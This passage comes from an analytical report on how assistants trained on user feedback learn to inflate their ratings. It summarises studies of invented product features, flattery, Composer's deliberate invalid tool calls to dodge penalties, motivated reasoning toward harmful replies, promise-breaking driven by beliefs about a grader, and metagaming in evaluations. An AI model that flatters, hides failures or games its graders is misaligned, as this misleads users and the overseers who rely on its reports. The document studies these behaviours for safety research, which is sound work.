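Earlier simulations of recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles people see next, produced similar behavior. Williams and colleagues cite Krueger and colleagues (2020), Carroll and colleagues (2022), and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023). In their small simulations, the systems learned to get better feedback by shifting users' preferences over time, which corresponds to the shifted standard.

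A small world is much easier to explore than language. If a recommender chooses among five topics, there are only 25 possible pairs of consecutive choices, and it can try each of them thousands of times. An assistant can write an enormous number of messages, so it may never try the second half of a high-reward sequence after the first. These simulations therefore show that a learner can find a way of raising its reward that takes several steps, when one exists and exploration is easy. They don't measure how often an assistant would find one in Dana's month of conversations.

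### Ratings given after the outcome is known

In most of these experiments, the reward came from judgements of the replies as written. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes if users rate replies after seeing the result. Its main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but has to ask the assistant which of three products have it. The customer then buys one of the three or nothing.

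The researchers defined the real value of the help separately from the rating. Buying nothing counts as 0, and buying a product without the required feature counts as −1. If the customer buys a product with the feature, the value is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest one counts as 1.

When a version of Llama 2 was trained on simulated customers' immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the real value of its help fell to −0.71. It had learned to exaggerate the products' good features and to hide or invent others, such as claiming 8K resolution for televisions that lacked it. In the alternative method, the simulated customers gave their ratings after a language model had simulated what happened following the purchase. Training on these later ratings produced a lower average rating, 0.41,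 but a positive real value, 0.18. When the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes, the real value was still 0.12.

The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 on 200 real people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
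|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the help | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost the same, but their later ratings differed by more than a point, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have missed the difference.

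Liang and colleagues also explain mathematically why waiting helps. Suppose that help brings some benefit $r$ at each later step, between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that each step counts only $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If a person compares two options after seeing $N$ steps of their outcomes, the difference they see is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

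This limit shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. If a step is a day and each day counts 10% less than the previous one, after 30 days the possible error is about 4% of the largest possible difference in value. By that reasoning, Dana's April survey should be a good measure of what she gained from March.

But the result assumes that the user sees the outcomes and judges them by preferences that stay the same. Several ways of inflating ratings can make one of these assumptions false. Having users rate after the outcome clearly reduces how much an assistant can gain from making false promises, or from hiding failures that users discover before they rate.

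An assistant could also keep steering users away from tasks. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so that rating would not correct an assistant that had talked someone out of a suitable purchase. Similarly, a user who gives up on booking a flight may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

The experiment offers only a little evidence about agreement. Liang and colleagues ran a general test of how much a model changes its answers when the user's stated preference changes, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the version trained on later ratings scored 0.667. The differences are small, though both versions had trained only on shopping. A buyer can find out that a television has the wrong resolution, but few events would show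 as plainly that Dana was wrong about her landlord.

The study didn't test the other ways of inflating ratings, but we can infer how a later rating might affect some of them. Lowering expectations could become more effective, because a customer who expected a mediocre television may be delighted with an ordinary one. Attachment doesn't depend on a prediction that the outcome could prove wrong, and a shifted standard would influence the later rating too.

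### Weaknesses that experimenters write in

In all these simulations, the researchers decided how the users would behave. Williams and colleagues made the booking tool fail and described some users as gullible. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies repeated training on a model's own outputs, one simulated user was told to "give only positive feedback". These choices are reasonable for testing whether training exploits a weakness, but the experiments can't show how common that weakness is among real people or how strongly it affects their ratings.

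Williams and colleagues respond that a weakness need not be common for training to exploit it, since 2% of users were enough. This is a good answer for agreement, because experiments show that real people reward approval, and for hidden failure, because few users can see what an assistant's tools do. It is less helpful for ways of raising ratings that depend on slow changes in a person. A simulated Dana becomes attached to her assistant only if her instructions, or the language model playing her, cause it. If an assistant never learns in training to raise its ratings through attachment, the reason may be that the simulated users couldn't become attached.

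Simulated users may also fail to behave as intended. *EAU* (2026) presents a method for training agents with simulated users and notes that these users sometimes make up answers or reveal information they should keep hidden. It mixes them with users that follow fixed rules, which are more predictable but less natural. *RLVER* (2025) trained assistants on simulated users' emotional reactions and found that the results depended closely on how the users behaved. More demanding users didn't necessarily produce better assistants.

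Results can depend heavily on which language model simulates the user. Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on 60 scenarios, and it won full agreement from 75% of the users simulated by GPT-5.6 Luna but only 45% of those simulated by Claude Haiku 4.5. With both simulators, it did better than the other persuaders they tested, so what it had learned wasn't limited to one simulator.

Researchers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator when a judge cannot distinguish its messages from those of the real user it imitates. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares how simulated people change their minds during a conversation with the changes that real people report. *UserArena* (2026) tests simulated shoppers over several visits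 by the same customer. The method that ranked first on all eight measures within a single visit ranked first on only five across visits.

Assistants already train with some of these improved simulators. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), an assistant learns to maximise its average rating over the turns of a conversation. But a simulated user can write like Dana, or change its mind when she would, without giving the answer she would give in April. Checking that answer would require ratings from real people who have used an assistant for a month, which is the data that simulation is supposed to replace.

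## What training on real users' feedback has produced

A few companies have trained on real users' reactions and published some of the results. Most of these reactions came within minutes, so they are better evidence about ways of inflating ratings within a single reply than about ways that take a month.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant on users' heart reactions, preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. Among new users with similar activity on their first day, those whose rate of giving hearts that day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the increase was 5%. The responses that earned these reactions may not be what brought users back, since people who like a product immediately may both react more and return more.

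The reward model trained on these hearts predicted them well. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. But it distinguished poorly between true and false answers, and it sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request. The team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

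They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,100 | About 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

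Users gave hearts 9.7% more often with the lower weight and 28% more often with the higher one. Hearts are so rare that the smaller gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length.

Helpfulness fell while hearts rose, as one would expect if the assistant had learned a way to inflate its ratings. The helpfulness scores come from a model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies, so the difference between two scores is more informative than the percentage change. If we read the scores as log odds, the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply in roughly 56% of comparisons, a modest loss that users' hearts did not reflect.

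Training on hearts also led the assistant to say goodbye at odd times. When a user greeted it partway through a conversation, a reply that scored highly for hearts was to say how nice it had been to chat and wish the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" on every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as how else they could help.

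Goodbyes easily met the three conditions for learning a lever. The model already said "bye" in seven replies out of a thousand, and replies with "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. There was also plenty of data, because the training set contained 100,000 hearts. If hearts had nothing to do with goodbyes, about 720 of those replies would contain the word, give or take 30 or so by chance. With twice the usual chance of a heart, the number would be about 1,440. (This assumes that "bye" was as common in the training data as in the original version's replies.)

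The covariance condition requires only that goodbyes and hearts occur together, whatever the reason. Here, that is probably because users often give a heart as they leave, which is also when an assistant says goodbye. A warm last message may also make people feel better about the whole chat, as the peak-end rule suggests, but these data can't separate the two explanations. If the model had learned why goodbyes went with hearts, it would have said goodbye only to users who were about to leave, but it said goodbye to users who had just said hello.

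Goodbyes also explain very little of the gain. The highest weight made them about two percentage points more common, so even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

A later signal might discourage an assistant from ending conversations too early, because a user who is sent away gets no more help. But Han and colleagues warn that signals can be much harder to model if they are very long-term, like retention, or unrelated to particular replies. Dana's survey answer would probably have both problems, because it comes late and may depend only slightly on any one reply.

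### Thumbs-up for invented characters

Another team at Meta, Nie and colleagues, found the same problem with endings while developing the model behind the invented characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and wishes for a good night are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favour flattery.

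They found three other biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up for an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
- The proportion of positive reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the reply.
- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the reply.

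The bias against questions matters most for the policy because it changes which reply scores highest. If training compares several replies to the same message, Dana's good mood or choice of topic would raise all their scores equally and so cancel out.

Nie and colleagues decided not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. When they build training examples, they rank candidate replies partly by two of the predictions: whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether the user will continue the conversation. Users' reactions therefore still influence the model, but training optimizes for them less strongly. The main reward comes from the preferences of trained annotators.

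An earlier failure contributed to this caution. On users' conversations, a reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for typical successful versions. On internal test conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, about as many people used the chatbot as before, but they used it 2.9% less. Version 12 had learned habits, including heavy use of emojis, that raised its scores from the reward model but didn't work on people. The team now tries to keep the rate on users' conversations below 65%.

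In one experiment, the researchers removed emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that it couldn't reward them directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues think the model was copying, and exaggerating, the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Another possible explanation is that emojis tend to accompany cheerful wording, which the reward model could still see and reward. In either case, removing the direct reward for a habit may not be enough to stop it from spreading.

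Both Meta teams trained on one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed. Their results include no ways of inflating ratings over several replies, but because of this setup, that isn't evidence that a model can't learn them from users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

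OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

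Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose flattery raises the reward from users' thumbs by 0.2 and lowers the main reward by 0.05, and the weights on the two rewards add up to one. Training then makes flattery rarer as long as the weight on thumbs is below 0.2. If that weight starts at 0.1 and each of two changes adds 0.08, either change alone brings it to only 0.18, so testing each one separately would find nothing wrong. Both together bring it to 0.26, and training makes flattery more common.

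OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so we can't say how much of the flattery came from that reward. The company also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in a live test seemed to like the new version. But such live tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and usage patterns. If training on approval has taught a model to flatter, a test that measures approval will make the flattery look like an improvement. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mainly because of its tone and style, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

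OpenAI then promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when live tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. For GPT-5, it used sycophancy scores as a reward signal during training. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, and it should reduce sycophantic agreement and praise. It wouldn't necessarily affect ways of inflating ratings that the scores don't measure, such as making a show of effort.

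In its first statement, the company also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure this. If it uses a later survey, the difficulties with late ratings apply.

### Choices between two replies

OpenAI has trained on much more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

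We estimated earlier that a way of inflating ratings that appears in one reply in a thousand would require roughly 200,000 ratings. OpenAI could collect that many choices between pairs of replies within days, even if users answered only one pair in ten, though a choice between two replies isn't quite the same as a rating.

The Journal reported that GPT-4o did very well with users, but that early versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly better on internal tests of science and reasoning. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was inflating its ratings, because a model can become clearer or more pleasant to talk to without getting better at science, and users may be right to value that. Some staff still warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

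Some users became very attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it would retire the model in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Some of them protested, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved.

This is weak evidence that attachment can grow out of small habits that users reward one reply at a time. People who still used an old model in 2026 were probably among its most attached users, and nobody has shown that fewer people would have become so attached to a version without this training. We also don't know whether their attachment raised the ratings they gave.

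### Escaping a bad rating

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, which writes and changes programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours. Live tests of Composer 1.5 suggest that this training produced real improvements. The share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

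Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. The first involved tool calls, the requests a model makes to open a file or run a command. Cursor used to throw out training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it was never penalized for those failures.

This is a process lever, because it changes which pieces of work receive a rating. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but a simpler explanation is possible. On a hard task, most ordinary attempts fail, and each failure makes similar attempts less likely. Broken calls never receive a penalty, so their share can grow as other attempts become less common. This could happen even if the model had no information that a rating existed. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

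The second trick Composer learned was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The reward depended partly on the edits it made, so code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Composer made edits much less often until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Its avoidance of risky edits resembles the behavior of the simulated booking assistant, which talked users out of their trips when its tool was broken.

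Training on heart reactions at Meta halved the number of follow-up questions the assistant asked, while the reward at Cursor encouraged questions. Asking a question sometimes helps the user and sometimes lets the assistant avoid work. Whether training makes questions more common depends on small details of how a company turns behaviour into rewards, so it is difficult to predict from psychology alone which ways of inflating ratings an assistant will learn.

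Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done. That is plausible for programming, where the user can run the code, but less convincing for Dana's evening conversations, where she has no similar way to check whether the assistant has misjudged her landlord. Even at Cursor, the model learned both tricks despite demanding users.

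The company expects future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Users will then rate less often, but each rating will cover a finished piece of work. Such a rating would be closer to Dana's survey than a reaction to a single edit is.

Cursor's report covers only tricks that the developers discovered and chose to publish. OpenAI explained its update after a public failure, and Han and colleagues withheld the actual rates of heart reactions from their comparison of ten versions. Published cases probably over-represent the tricks that are easiest to notice, because a company can't report one it has missed. A company may also have commercial reasons not to report a trick that works.

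### High ratings for bad advice

Anthropic's data on Claude show which conversations users rate highly, but not what training on those ratings would do. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm that a user's colleagues are spying on them, declare a partner toxic, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

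Among 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, only about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The most common way of distorting beliefs was validating what the user already thought, which is a form of agreement and praise. Users often asked for this validation and then built on it.

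The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions, and results were similar across topics.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs, but it was still above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief.

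How the researchers identified these cases explains part of the difference. They often inferred that users had acted against their own values from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and a user who has just written that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Their evidence of false beliefs included approving remarks like "you've opened my eyes", and people who hold a false belief usually don't know that it is false. Ratings fell when users recognised the harm, so we shouldn't conclude that bad actions lower ratings in general.

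These figures also don't measure a reward gap, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who confide in an assistant may be more grateful whatever it tells them. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point because they randomly assigned people to an approving or a disapproving model.

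The raters may also be unusual. Anthropic points out that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Rating a conversation on Claude shares its full text with the company, which could discourage people from rating their most private ones.

In the rated sample, conversations with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, so the increase cannot be confidently attributed to training on ratings. Different people may have started to give feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have taken up less of the sample as models made fewer of them.

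### A neutral preference model

Companies don't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model that learns from comparisons between replies. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. With Claude's help, the researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out replies that would take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each prompt.

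When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups, such replies stayed about as common. By the best-of-$N$ formula, the behaviour therefore had almost no overall covariance with high scores. A low base rate can't explain this result, because the researchers had chosen prompts that often produced the behaviour.

The reward gap could be positive in some kinds of conversation and negative in others, yet average near zero, as it did for agreement in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. The program that classified the replies was also noisy, and the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

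If the result holds, this preference model would neither encourage nor discourage the behaviour. In the invented GPT-4o example, the main reward was lower for flattering replies, so flattery spread only once the weight on users' thumbs passed 0.2. With a neutral main reward, any weight on thumbs, however small, would favour these replies, provided that the behaviour really causes the higher ratings and no other part of training counteracts their effect.

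### What a later rating would correct

As with hidden failures, a late rating can correct only the harm that a user has discovered by then. Suppose the assistant writes an angry message for Dana to send to her landlord, and he stops negotiating. She wishes she had sent something calmer, and in April she may well tap no. But if the assistant instead convinces her, wrongly, that he has been cheating her all along, she will still be grateful for the warning in April unless something changes her mind.

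We can estimate how many users would have to find out. Let $q$ be the share who discover the harm before they rate, $g$ the gain in ratings from those who don't, and $L$ the loss from those who do. The average effect on ratings is

$$(1-q)\,g - q\,L$$

We can set $g$ to the third of a standard deviation that approval gained in the live chats, and $L$ to the 0.56 standard deviations by which ratings differed when the AI diary failed to remember something. The effect then stays positive until about 37% of users have found out. This threshold is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different settings and from immediate ratings. A discovery that ends a friendship would probably lower the rating much more.

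Of the 1.5 million conversations sampled, 0.048% showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs of a distorted action. Ratings therefore failed to discourage false beliefs, the more common of the two. Both figures are probably too low, because they include only what users revealed within a single conversation.

A survey could reveal some harm that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't. Someone who regrets a message two weeks later is unlikely to look up the old conversation and change their rating, but might remember it when a survey asks about the whole month.

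## Levers that need planning or knowledge of the rating process

Ordinary training is enough to explain the extra goodbyes at Meta, the flattery of GPT-4o and the broken tool calls at Cursor. An assistant that held back good news until the day before Dana's survey would be harder to explain this way, because it would have to know that a survey was coming and delay the message for its later effect.

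### Four requirements

To use a lever, an assistant may need up to four things:

1. A habit, meaning that training has made certain words more likely in a certain kind of conversation. Wishing Dana a lovely evening takes nothing more.
2. A reading of the user, based on the current conversation or on stored notes. Without one, an assistant can't flatter only the people who enjoy flattery.
3. A plan across messages, such as warning Dana now in order to rescue her later.
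4. Knowledge of the rating: when it happens, who gives it and what the company uses it for.

A model can have some of these capabilities without the others. For example, it could know about a survey without planning for it, or plan weeks of conversation without knowing that anyone will rate them.

An assistant can respond to a cue that coincides with a rating without knowing about the rating. For example, training could make an assistant warmest at the end of the month, when users are surveyed, if its instructions include the date. If the company then moved the survey to the 15th, that assistant would still be warmest at the end of the month, at least until further training. An assistant that knew about the survey and planned for it would adjust straight away.

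Nearly every lever has a version that needs only habit and another that needs more.

| Lever | Version that needs only habit | More demanding version | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and praise | Compliments most letters | Compliments only users who respond well | Reading the user |
| Warm ending | Closes with good wishes | Holds back good news until just before the survey | Planning, knowledge of the survey |
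| Visible effort | Lists the sources it checked | Lists them only for users whom they impress | Reading the user |
| Hidden failure | Reports a failed upload as a success | Hides only failures that Dana won't discover before she rates | Planning, knowledge of the survey |
| Reminders of past help | Mentions the rescued CV now and then | Mentions it on 31 March | Knowledge of the survey |
| Lowered expectations | Follows a gloomy forecast with a rescue, as many stories do | Exaggerates the risk only in a dispute it expects Dana to win | Reading the user, planning |
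| Elicited commitment | Asks on Fridays what went better | Has Dana practise the answer to the survey's own question | Planning, knowledge of the survey |
| Attachment | Asks after Dana's sister | Discourages Dana from confiding in friends | Reading the user, planning |
| Shifted standard | Praises "feeling heard" | Moves Dana's standard towards whatever the survey asks about | Planning, knowledge of the survey |
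| Steering who rates and when | Asks for a heart after a good answer | Tells only satisfied users to look out for the survey | Reading the user, knowledge of the survey |

Lowering users' expectations out of habit is the least certain lever, because the model would need to have absorbed a whole script from its training text. Reading the user seems easiest to add, since simulated training taught a small model to single out two users in a hundred.

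The more demanding version of a lever doesn't always raise ratings much. In the four-week happiness study, the last week had a weight of 0.20 in the overall judgement. If good news lifts Dana's last week by half a standard deviation, it raises her rating by about 0.1. The news would also have raised her average for the month if she had received it two weeks earlier, so delaying it gains less than 0.1. Hiding only the failures she won't discover could gain more, because it avoids the low ratings that follow discovery.

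### What a model can find out about its ratings

The update after Dana answers yes makes some of the words from March more likely, but it contains no description of the survey, its date or its purpose. Greater intelligence wouldn't help the model much here. If the survey goes out by email and Dana never mentions it, their conversations contain no trace of it.

The model could still learn about the survey in other ways. Dana might say that she has received an email asking whether the assistant was good for her, and the assistant might store a note about it. The company's instructions could mention the survey, and so could news articles, help pages or company announcements in the training text. OpenAI has publicly promised to measure long-term usefulness, and later models may well be trained on text containing that promise. Heart and thumbs-up buttons are harder to keep secret because so many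 people have written about them.

Who gives the rating also matters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users rate their own conversations, or annotators chat with the model themselves, the model gets some information about the rater from every message they write.

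### How planning changes the arithmetic

Training needed about 22 million rated months to learn a lever made of three acts that raise the reward only when combined, because it had to learn each act separately. If a model instead forms the plan "warn, wait, rescue" in 1% of months and carries it out every time, the three acts always occur together. Forming the plan then raises the reward by the full 0.2, and about 20,000 rated months are enough.

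Training can also reinforce the plan and the reply together, if the model writes "warn her now, so that the result looks better later" in its private reasoning and that text is rewarded along with the reply. But the model has to keep to its plan for weeks, and an assistant that starts each conversation with only a few stored notes must either find the plan in those notes or work it out again.

A general tendency to consider how a reply will be rated could be easier to learn than any particular lever. Suppose ten levers each raise the rating by 0.2, and each is used in a different 0.1% of months. Learning one of them separately takes about 196,000 rated months. If all ten come from the same line of reasoning, that reasoning occurs in 1% of months, and 20,000 rated months are enough to learn it.

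A planning model might use a lever without ever having been rewarded for it. If training has taught the model to aim for high ratings, and it can predict that people enjoy being rescued, it could lower Dana's expectations. Training would then have to meet the three conditions for learning a lever only for the general tendency to aim for high ratings.

### Reasons that models give

Researchers can look for plans by reading what a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues trained one of their models on therapy conversations in which 10% of users rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. They then gave the model a scratchpad that the simulated user couldn't see, and compared its reasoning under two different descriptions of the same user's character.

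In its reasoning, the model almost always defended the harmful reply as good for the user, even in cases designed to make that as hard as possible. Quite often it was willing to deceive or manipulate the user for the user's supposed benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim without that excuse. The reasoning almost never led the model back to a safe answer. When the researchers confronted the model about treating users differently, it either refused to continue or admitted that it had tailored its replies.

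Some of these passages, taken literally, describe a strategy. But the model had not written any reasoning during training, so its habit of encouraging harmful urges formed without written reasoning. What a model writes may also not reflect what produces its answer, so kind-sounding reasons don't rule out a hidden strategy either. Each therapy conversation lasted only one turn, so the model had no later message to plan for.

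The researchers call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's tendency to find arguments for what they already want to do. They speculate that the model had learned the justifications it gave to users and began to repeat them in private. It also seemed able to refer to the real reasons for treating users differently, although nobody had trained it to explain them. That suggests some knowledge of its own behaviour, which falls far short of planning.

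Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found similar excuses in a model that did write out its reasoning during training. They taught a set of rules, which included avoiding harm, to versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. All the models ended up giving harmful answers about equally often. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the versions taught the rules argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original. One excuse was that a shiv, an improvised knife, is only a small weapon.

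The excuses seem to come from a conflict between what the model was taught to value and what it was later rewarded for. An assistant trained first to be honest and then on users' ratings might similarly reason, whenever it overpraises Dana's letters, that she needs encouragement. A developer who read this reasoning would see concern for Dana, whether or not training on ratings had caused the praise.

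### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what a model believes about its ratings and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for graders, the automated processes that score a model's work. The paper calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which excludes a model that has only learned habits that score well.

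The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's texts described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's texts reversed these preferences. The texts never showed an AI acting on either preference, so neither copy could imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

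The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its training, before any safety training. With a late version, the copy that had read about a grader rewarding task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The model therefore became more responsive to its grader's supposed wishes as training went on.

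The two copies had the same history of rewards and differed only in what they had read. An article about how a company surveys its users might likewise change an assistant's behaviour before any survey answers were used in training. However, the researchers used about 4,600 documents for each planted belief, while a real survey might appear on only a few help pages. In early trials, models could answer direct questions about the planted facts but often failed to use them in their work, so the researchers had to change the training to make the models recall the facts more readily.

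These experiments concern programming, where training rewards are strong and the prompt often hints at how the work will be graded. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model could please users out of habit in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. If so, Dana's assistant might inflate her rating out of habit in the evening, but try to satisfy a grader when it writes code for someone else.

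### From simple tricks to pleasing the grader

A model can learn a simple trick it didn't know in advance if it sometimes tries it by chance. The simulated booking assistant found its lies through random sampling. In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b at first cheated on 3% of a set of coding tasks that it could not solve honestly, and training that rewarded cheating on other tasks raised this to 38%.

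More elaborate tricks seem harder for models to learn. In 2024, Denison and colleagues tried to lead models from sycophancy to tampering with their own rewards. According to Williams and colleagues, this took a carefully designed sequence of training tasks, and the models still tampered only very rarely.

More recent evidence suggests that learning to cheat can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about its grader. Højmark and colleagues repeated their test on gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. Planted beliefs shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat. They also cite a 2025 study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on open cheating made misbehaviour more common on prompts unlike those used in training.

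An assistant that had learned to inflate its ratings by habit might therefore become more inclined to work out what its raters want. But the cheating in these experiments was blatant, and the model could often tell that it was defeating a test. A habit like ending every chat with "I'm rooting for you!" gives an assistant much less reason to think about raters.

### Reasoning about ratings in training and in use

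Things other than cheating can also lead a model to think about its grader. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked such thinking through a part of o3's training in which successful cheating remained very rare. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that the task doesn't mention, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its work.

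Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of ability and in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the alignment tests, o3 went from writing that it was in such a test in 2% of cases to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, because metagaming also grew in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for a program that might be grading it. In many of the alignment tests, it misbehaved about as often as before or more often.

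Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, a program flagged about 0.03% of the assistant's turns as metagaming, and people confirmed them. None of these turns showed that the model knew where it was running. At that rate, if Dana's assistant writes 300 messages in March, there is about a 9% chance that at least one involves metagaming, so a lever that needed it every few days would fail almost every time.

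This rate covers only reasoning that the model wrote down and the program caught. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic also looked for awareness of a grader in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, and found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In another model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

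Both results come from training, where a grader really is present, so they don't tell us how often an assistant silently considers ratings while it talks to someone like Dana. Written reasoning may also become less useful for answering that question. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

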